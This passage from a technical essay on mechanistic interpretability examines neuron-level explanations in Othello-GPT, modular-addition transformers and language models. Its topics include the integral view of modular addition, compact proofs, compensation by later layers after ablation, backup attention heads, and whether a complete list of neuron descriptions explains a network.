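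A single direction that separates legal from illegal moves across the whole board differs in kind from 960 separate patterns. It describes how a move relates to the position before it, so describing neurons one at a time by the squares they respond to could easily miss it. However, the network may not use this direction. Every move in its training data was legal, so training did not require it to detect illegal ones, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

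The probe may instead detect a side effect of the illegal move. Cao and colleagues also measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next. This distance tends to be shorter at illegal moves. Without labelled examples, the distance alone detects illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, or about 0.75 when measured in the units of the best SAE. On the raw activations, it best detects moves that flank nothing, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a move flips no discs, so the network may have less of the board to update.

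## Modular addition and language models, where accounts built on neurons go further

Researchers have studied the neurons of Othello-GPT far more closely than those of other networks trained on games or puzzles, but their descriptions still don't cover a whole layer. Neuron-based explanations have worked better in small networks trained on modular addition, where one formula describes most of a layer. In language models, a few hundred or a few thousand neurons can be enough for one narrow task.

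### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network has 512 neurons and only 12,769 (113 × 113) possible inputs, so a program can check a claim about a neuron on every input. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, which it first memorised. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right too, a delayed jump in accuracy called grokking.

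The trained network places the numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a has the angle w · a, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding 113 makes k full turns and returns to the same point, so a sum and its remainder after division by 113 have the same position on the circle.

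The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum, for example

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The network uses five frequencies. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The table compares the right answer with one that is off by 8, assuming all five frequencies have equal weight.

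| Frequency k | Right answer | Off by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Frequency 14 barely separates the two answers, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The other frequencies make up for this.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 (84.6%) follow a single frequency. For each of them, a formula made of sines and cosines at that frequency, and products of two of these, explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The neuron's output weights also consist almost entirely of that frequency.

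Nanda and colleagues then replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values from their formulas and left the other 79 neurons unchanged. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. As in the later test of decision trees on Othello-GPT, the unchanged neurons could make up for errors in the formulas.

A stricter test avoids this weakness. The researchers kept only ten directions in the layer's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the loss fell by half, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. When they discarded those ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Maar's disc-flipping neurons failed a similar test in Othello-GPT, although Maar kept selected neurons rather than directions that run across many neurons.

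This result was possible because the task has an exact mathematical structure, the network has one layer, and the researchers could check every input. Most importantly, the 433 neurons share one kind of formula and differ only in its frequency and coefficients. A short description therefore fits nearly all of them, as one would expect if the network had learned an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics.

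### Neurons as slices of an integral

The formulas describe the neurons' activations, but they don't explain how a layer of simple thresholds comes to double angles or multiply cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, set out to explain this step. They used a simpler network that adds modulo 59 and also has 512 neurons. Its attention is fixed, so it always gives the two numbers equal weight. Averaging their positions on the circle gives

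cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The sum a + b now appears, but at half the angle it should have, so the neurons have to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had already described this method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm, but they confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input.

Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the weights. Each neuron has a phase φ, which is an angle of its own. Apart from scale factors, its activation and its weight on the answer c are

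activation = ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]

weight on c = cos(wc + 2φ)

The phase in the output weight is twice the phase in the input, and the phases of different neurons are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, whose height is the neuron's activation times the weight.

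This example uses invented numbers to keep the angles round. The problem is 1 + 1 modulo 12, so one step on the circle is 30°, and there are 12 neurons with phases 30° apart. The sum, 2, is at 60°, and half that angle is 30°. Seven neurons have an activation of zero, and the table shows the other five.

| Phase | Activation | Contribution to answer 2 | Contribution to answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
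| −90° | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.433 |
| −60° | 0.866 | 0.433 | 0.750 |
| −30° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0° | 0.866 | 0.433 | −0.750 |
| 30° | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.433 |
| Sum | | 1.366 | 0.000 |

Each slice is 30° wide, or 0.524 radians, so the two scores are 0.72 and 0. The exact integral gives 0.67 and 0, so twelve neurons are enough to come within about 7% of it.

The neuron at −60° contributes more to the wrong answer than to the right one, and the neurons at −90° and 30° lower the right answer's score. Direct attribution applied to the −60° neuron alone would show that it promotes 5, which is correct for this input but does not reveal that the layer adds numbers. Explaining the addition requires the whole set of neurons, because their errors cancel only if the phases cover the circle and the output phases are doubled.

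In the real network, the sum differs from the integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. These figures cover the half of the ReLU that does the doubling. (ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part integrates to zero.)

The account fits many networks but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Of these 100, 78 had doubled phases that fitted well at all main frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases. The integral was still a good approximation in most cases, with errors below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

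### When the remainder matters

For most neurons in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input, but the remainder also has a function.

If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the circle's centre, and the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero. That frequency then gives all answers nearly the same score. But most neurons also have a weaker component at twice their main frequency, and Yip and colleagues showed that this component raises the right answer's score in exactly these cases. As a result, a formula without the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) explains 98% of the variance in the logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula, which includes it.

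In the network that does addition modulo 113, discarding everything outside the ten main directions improved the loss. Here, however, discarding the last few percent as noise would have hidden how the network handles its hardest inputs. The size of the discarded part therefore doesn't indicate whether it matters.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies of modular addition, changing the training settings led to different circuits, and one-layer networks without attention used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers. Exact analysis is harder for other modular operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some of them have no analytical algorithm to compare the network with, and instead measures how concentrated the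 frequencies are.

### Measuring completeness with a proof

Ablation and replacement show how a network behaves only on the inputs researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the harder test of using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

Running the model on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Unlike ablation, such a proof assumes the worst possible values for the parts that the explanation doesn't cover. Anything missing from the explanation therefore makes the guaranteed accuracy lower or the proof longer.

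Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks have one attention head and no MLP neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to. The table shows averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
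| Run all 64⁴ inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and scores less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second but scores another 25 points lower. The 70.2% can be interpreted only alongside the length of the proof, since running the model on every input gives the highest score without explaining anything. It does not mean that the explanation covers 70% of the network.

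*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism. But a loose bound can also come from a crude proof. Yip and colleagues used the same approach for their integral and could guarantee only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, although the true error was 3% to 5%. They think the gap exists because they don't fully understand how the slices compensate for one another. The sum is too high where the phases are too dense and too low where they are too sparse, but the proof cannot account for these errors cancelling.

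Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could simplify a product of several weight matrices with little error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious obstacle for a network as deep as Othello-GPT. They also left networks with MLPs or LayerNorm to future work.

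### Arithmetic in language models

Language models also learn to add, but apparently not with one compact formula. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts of each model that produce the answer. They describe what they found as a bag of heuristics, the term Lin and her co-authors used for Othello-GPT.

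In Llama 3 8B, they first found a circuit made of MLP layers and a few attention heads. When they set everything else to its average over arithmetic problems, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. Their measure compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit. It is only a proxy for accuracy, because a right answer that comes a close second still scores near 1.

Nikankin and colleagues then reduced the MLPs in the 16 middle and late layers to the 200 most important neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The model still computed the answers, and they describe the circuit's performance as high, but the 96% figure is for the circuit with whole layers. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

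Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those results. A few such rules can single out one number. Suppose each of four neurons adds 1 to the logits of the results that fit its rule:

| Rule | 158 | 157 | 168 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 100 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
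| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, although none of the neurons computes 226 − 68.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. This share is not comparable with the share of board-pattern neurons in Othello-GPT, because they had already selected their neurons for importance and used a much looser standard. An arithmetic neuron qualified if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 0.6 with those its rule predicted.

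Removing the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In a second test, removing neurons chosen separately for each problem because their rules applied to it lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

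The account is weaker at explaining mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and these neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly smaller.

The neurons that remained in the reduced circuit also kept their real activations, whereas Singh and colleagues replaced neurons' activations in Othello-GPT with the values that their rules predict. The arithmetic experiment therefore shows that a small share of the neurons in the later layers is enough for arithmetic, but not that the descriptions of these neurons are enough.

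### Small circuits in ordinary language models

Interpretability researchers often assume that neurons are poor units for tracing a computation and use SAEs or similar tools instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

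They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, then scored circuits of different sizes on two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the difference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, so the ideal score is 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both. This total counts a neuron twice if it is in the circuit at two words.

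Earlier comparisons with SAEs used an MLP's outputs to the residual stream, each of which mixes many neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Neurons also avoid the uninterpreted reconstruction error that SAEs leave, because they are part of the model itself.

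Identifying two hundred neurons is not enough to explain the model's behavior, because an explanation also has to cover how the neurons affect each other. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just over 80%. They report this as 10% of the candidate connections, but 1,000 neurons form only about 500,000 pairs, which would make it 20%. Either way, there are too many connections for a person to read one by one.

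They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

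One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar role in other questions. When Arora and colleagues changed its activation alone, the model answered with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions they tried. This is better causal evidence for a single neuron than Nanda had for L5N1393. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and Arora and colleagues don't report whether these neurons could produce the answer without the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

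### Training networks to have simpler circuits

Another approach is to train a network so that its neurons are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

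They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each one, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right choice a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

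The clearest example is the circuit that closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

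A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers put this explanation to a demanding test by using it to predict an error. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some nodes had one meaning across all the training text, and others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also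 had other functions.

Explaining a sparse network also doesn't explain the original, ordinary network. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

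*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, including the coding model from Gao and colleagues, can be interpreted individually. The same method did not work for the weights of dense models, so the improvement seems to come from how the sparse models were trained and not just from a better method of interpretation.

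## Why accurate descriptions of neurons need not add up

Descriptions of similar quality have given very different results when researchers used them to replace neurons or choose which to keep. Formulas could replace 433 neurons in the modular addition network with almost no loss, and decision trees could replace many neurons in Othello-GPT. But keeping only the neurons that matched Maar's flipping rules was mostly no better than keeping none. The outcome depends on how well each description fits its neuron, how the errors combine, and what the rest of the network does.

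### How errors combine

We can split a neuron's contribution to a logit, c, into the part that its description predicts, d, and an error, e:

c = d + e

A regression tree predicts the average of the positions in each leaf, so d and e are uncorrelated on the training positions. The variance of c is then the variance of d plus the variance of e, and R² is d's share of the total. If the errors are also uncorrelated with the other neurons' descriptions, the same holds for a sum of neurons:

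R² of the sum = Var(Σd) / (Var(Σd) + Var(Σe))

Suppose ten neurons each make a contribution with a variance of 1, and a description of each neuron predicts its contribution with an R² of 0.7. If the predicted parts always rise and fall together by equal amounts, their sum is ten times a single one and has a variance of 10² × 0.7 = 70. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a variance of only 10 × 0.3 = 3. The R² for the sum of the contributions is then 70/73, or 0.96, compared with 0.7 for each neuron.

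Now suppose two neurons work against each other. The first has a variance of 1 and the second 0.64, again with an R² of 0.7 each, and the second's described part is exactly −0.8 times the first's. The sum of the described parts is then 0.2 times the first's described part, with a variance of 0.2² × 0.7 = 0.028. The errors are independent, so their sum has a variance of 0.3 + 0.192 = 0.492. The R² for the neurons' sum is therefore 0.028/0.520, or about 0.05, even though each description explains 70% of its own neuron's variance.

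The table adds some variations.

| Neurons | Described parts | Errors | Var(Σd) | Var(Σe) | R² of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | agree | independent | 70 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Ten | agree | agree | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Ten | independent | independent | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Ten | independent | agree | 7 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Two | oppose | independent | 0.028 | 0.492 | 0.05 |
| Two | oppose | oppose | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.70 |

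Trees may have been able to replace so many neurons because the trees' errors average out. Each square has about ten board-pattern neurons, most of which promote the same move, so if one tree is wrong in a given position, the others may still be right. But trees for neurons that promote the same move could easily make the same errors, because every tree stops after four questions and has no feature for whether a move is legal. Correlating the errors of the published trees would test this.

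Opposing effects are a bigger problem in a network where many rules correct one another. In Nanda's patching experiment, two neurons in layer 7 changed C0's logit by +2.43 and −2.47, for a total of −0.04. A 5% error in describing either effect would put the total off by 0.12, three times the size of the total itself.

However, neurons that cancel don't always have independent errors. If the second neuron responds to the first one's output and removes 80% of it, it also removes 80% of the part of that output the description didn't capture, and the R² stays at 0.70. Independent errors, which would lower the R², are more likely when the two neurons follow separate rules that fail in different positions, as in a bag of heuristics.

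A low R² may also matter little if the sum itself is small. In the example with an R² of 0.05, the typical error is 0.7 (the square root of 0.492). If the sum is measured in logits, this error is small compared with the gap of about nine between legal and illegal moves, but it is enough to double the odds of one legal move against another.

### Shares that shrink along a path

Lin could account for only 20–25% of the change in C4 because she had to multiply two partial shares. Shares multiply in the same way whenever someone traces a signal back through several steps. If they explain 80% of the signal at each step, they explain 64% after two steps and 33% after five. To explain 90% after eight steps, they would need to explain nearly 99% at every step.

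Following more inputs at each step raises the coverage, but the number of paths grows quickly. Following ten inputs at each of three steps produces 1,000 paths.

The shares can also give a false impression of completeness. Suppose a signal of 1 is the sum of contributions of 1, 2 and −2. Someone who traces only the first appears to have explained 100% of the signal, but has missed the two largest contributions, which cancel here but might not in another position.

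A small traced share can still be enough to predict what happens. For example, if a neuron becomes active when its input exceeds 1 and it normally receives 3.5, an account that covers 60% of this input predicts 2.1. The account correctly predicts that the neuron is active but underestimates how strongly. Facts about the board are discrete, and a threshold can turn an imprecise signal back into a clear yes or no. The traced share measures how much of a number the account covers, so it can be much lower than the share of positions in which the account would predict the right outcome. Measuring that second share requires replacing each step with its description and running the network.

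### When other parts compensate

Nanda saw that the last MLP in Othello-GPT lowered one move's logit, but lowered it less when he patched another part of the network. He linked this compensation to dropout.

Dropout may contribute, but compensation also occurs without it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than direct attribution predicts, even though it removes the layer's own contribution and may disrupt later layers too. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

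In some cases, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more than before. In others, late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less once the earlier attention layer stopped raising it. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". The table compares the two mechanisms using invented numbers.

| | Component | Later part, intact | Later part, after ablation | Logit, intact | Logit, after ablation |
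|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Ablation lowers the logit by 0.3 in both the backup and erasure cases. With a backup, the component supplies the whole logit in the intact network, so the 0.3 drop misses most of its contribution. With erasure, 0.3 is the component's net effect, because most of what it writes never reaches the output. The change Nanda saw in the last MLP looks like erasure.

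*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested for compensation on ordinary text instead of a narrow task, and ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers. Several families of models compensated, but the amount varied. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one word and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another, and sometimes the right answer's logit even rose after the ablation.

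Some of this compensation needs no other component to respond. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, and LayerNorm then divides the stream by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head that contributed h changes the logit by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × h

Suppose the logit is 8, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.16 − 0.51 = −0.35 instead of −0.50, so the 2% change in scale offsets 30% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

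They traced another part of the compensation to a few erasure neurons in the last MLP. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did this for different prompts. In Pythia-160M, a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the words where compensation was greatest.

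Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single, simple explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it has one. An ordinary ablation compares the model only with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a later part that switches on after the loss from one that always responds in proportion to the component's signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1).

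Over this range, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later part contributes regardless of the core neurons, and γ is how strongly it follows them. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, so they worked against the core neurons. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted two intermediate settings, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation removes a signal that these parts were already opposing, and doesn't recruit them.

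The two conclusions are more compatible than they sound. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over many prompts, while Rushing and Nanda describe irregularity between individual words. A relationship can be linear on average even when individual cases vary widely. Most of the evidence for these lines also comes from the true-or-false task and from directions chosen for their connection to words about truth and falsity. The lines level off when the core signal moves beyond its natural range. On a second task, completing a sentence with the right name, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older language model. Seven followed the same law, and all seven worked against the signal.

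These findings matter for Othello-GPT because an erasure neuron may respond to the network's own intermediate results. McGrath and colleagues warn that such neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. For example, the layer 7 neurons that lower the logits of legal moves fit the description "C0 is legal", but they may be reading C0's logit. The two descriptions agree unless someone intervenes on the network. Raising C0's logit without changing the board should make the neurons respond only if they are reading the logit.

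Compensation is less of a problem for finding the components that matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even when ablation understates their importance. But a full explanation must also predict how much each move's probability changes, which requires describing how neurons respond to one another.

### What the descriptions leave out

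Even perfect descriptions of the neurons would not cover attention, which holds about a third of Othello-GPT's parameters. Both *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describe attention heads that carry information about the board from earlier moves to later ones.

Researchers can describe attention heads too, so this is a gap in coverage more than an objection to describing components. But errors in the description of attention carry over to predictions about the neurons. Maar's simplified version of the heads reproduced the original reading for 81.8% of occupied squares. If the errors were independent and nothing corrected them, a neuron that depends on the owners of two discs would receive both readings unchanged only about 67% of the time (0.818²). An accurate description of that neuron could still give the wrong prediction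 because the readings it was applied to were wrong.

Treating neurons as on or off also loses information. Suppose a neuron is on in 5% of positions, exactly when its pattern is present, so its F1 is 1. Its activation is then 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. A description that predicts the average, 1, whenever the pattern is present has an R² of only 0.79. If the neuron adds 1.5 times its activation to a move's logit, the stronger activation multiplies that move's odds by about 4.5 compared with the weaker one, but the description predicts the same effect for both.

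In Othello-GPT, this difference may not reach the output if layer 7 trims high logits to a common level. The modular addition network, however, relies completely on the graded part of its neurons' activations, because they have to follow a smooth curve.

### Neurons that matter only together

The neurons without good descriptions may each do very little but still matter together. In layer 5, 1,135 neurons have trees with an R² of 0.7 or less. Suppose each of them changed a move's logit by just 0.01, too little to notice when ablating neurons one at a time. If the changes were in random directions, they would typically add up to about 0.3. If they were all in the same direction, they would add up to more than 11, enough to close the gap between legal and illegal moves.

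Redundant neurons are just as hard to find. If either of two neurons is enough to make the model predict that C0 is legal, removing only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant until someone removes them together.

Attention heads in GPT-2 small behave similarly. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name, and eight others act as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

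Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact network, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. They therefore measure each component's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for components whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the known backups with a score of 0.941. The best of the methods that examine only the intact network scored 0.665.

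A component can look dormant while still responding to the main signal. In the formula from Ahmad and colleagues, suppose a later head has an "own" contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −0.5. The head contributes nothing at the normal setting, λ = 1, and 0.5 at λ = 0, when the main signal is gone. Its contribution changes in proportion to changes in the main signal throughout, yet ablating it in the intact network would show no effect.

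The same method could test the undescribed neurons in Othello-GPT by ablating each of the 1,135 in layer 5 twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the 913 well-described ones. This would take about 2,270 ablations, whereas testing every pair among the 1,135 would take more than 640,000. Removing 913 neurons does a lot of damage, so some effects might grow only because the network is in an unusual state. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by also removing other sets of heads that did similar damage, and found that this did not reveal the backups.

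Accuracy fell sharply when Singh and colleagues removed the well-described neurons, so the undescribed neurons are apparently not enough on their own. The model may need both groups, however, so this result does not show that it can do without the undescribed ones.

### Would a complete list explain the network?

Even if researchers solved all these problems and correctly described each of the 16,384 neurons, it would still be debatable whether the list explained the network or only restated it.

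Each neuron's decision tree would have up to 15 questions and 16 predicted values, so a list of trees for all the neurons would have at most about 508,000 entries. That is shorter than what it describes, since the neurons' input weights alone number 8.4 million. Someone who spent a minute on each neuron could read the list in about seven weeks of full-time work. But it would still be thousands of times longer than the rules of Othello, and it would not show how the neurons affect one another. There are about 117 million possible connections between pairs of neurons in different layers.

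One view is that an explanation should be as long as the mechanism requires. If the network is a lookup table, the table is the true explanation, and a shorter account, such as a program that applies the rules of Othello, would describe a different system.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), defines understanding in a way that is compatible with this view. Understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The definition sets no limit on length, so a very long list could satisfy it. Such a list could also pass a test the review suggests, which is to use an explanation to build replacement parts, as researchers had done by hand for curve detectors in an image network.

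The opposing view is that an explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains. The network's weights are already a complete and exact account of what it computes, so if length didn't matter, copying them out would count as understanding. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but taken to the limit it would have one unit for every example, which they consider clearly less interpretable. They mention minimising description length as a possible alternative to optimising for sparsity. Description length includes both the account itself and the corrections needed wherever it is wrong, so neither a long list without errors nor a short rule with many exceptions is automatically best.

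They also connect mechanistic interpretability with the hypothesis that networks generalise by reusing the same computation in many cases. A list that describes each case separately could be accurate without showing this reuse.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "lookup table", which could mean a table of games or a table of board patterns. Othello-GPT can't be a table of games, since it still played almost perfectly when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree from its training data. A table of 960 board patterns covers every position that can occur and is far shorter than the behaviour it explains. The remaining question is whether an explanation must also be shorter than the mechanism.

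The board patterns have a shorter account than the list, because one sentence generates all 960 entries. That sentence explains why the network has these entries and not others, but only the list records which neurons store them. Nobody has found such a sentence for rules like L1N421's. If none exists, the list is the best possible account, even if it is unsatisfying.

In the modular addition network, treating the neurons as slices of one integral explained how they work together, which their individual formulas had not. That is a reason to keep looking for shared structure even after every neuron has a good description, though there may not be any.

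An explanation can also have few rules but many parameters. The law that Ahmad and colleagues propose for compensation fits on one line, but every direction needs its own slope and constants. If Othello-GPT works like this, explaining it might take a few general rules and a long table of parameters.

Sharkey and colleagues are unsure how much of the computation in real networks could be written as clean symbolic code, and how long that code would be. Othello-GPT is small enough to test this. Researchers could replace the separate trees with a few templates, such as "a board pattern starting at square s in direction r", and fit only s, r and a strength for each neuron. They could then compare how well the network plays with the templates and with the trees. If a few templates did as well as thousands of trees, the list of neuron descriptions would be only a first step towards an explanation.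 If every attempt to shorten the description made the network play worse, that would be evidence that the network consists of many separate rules.
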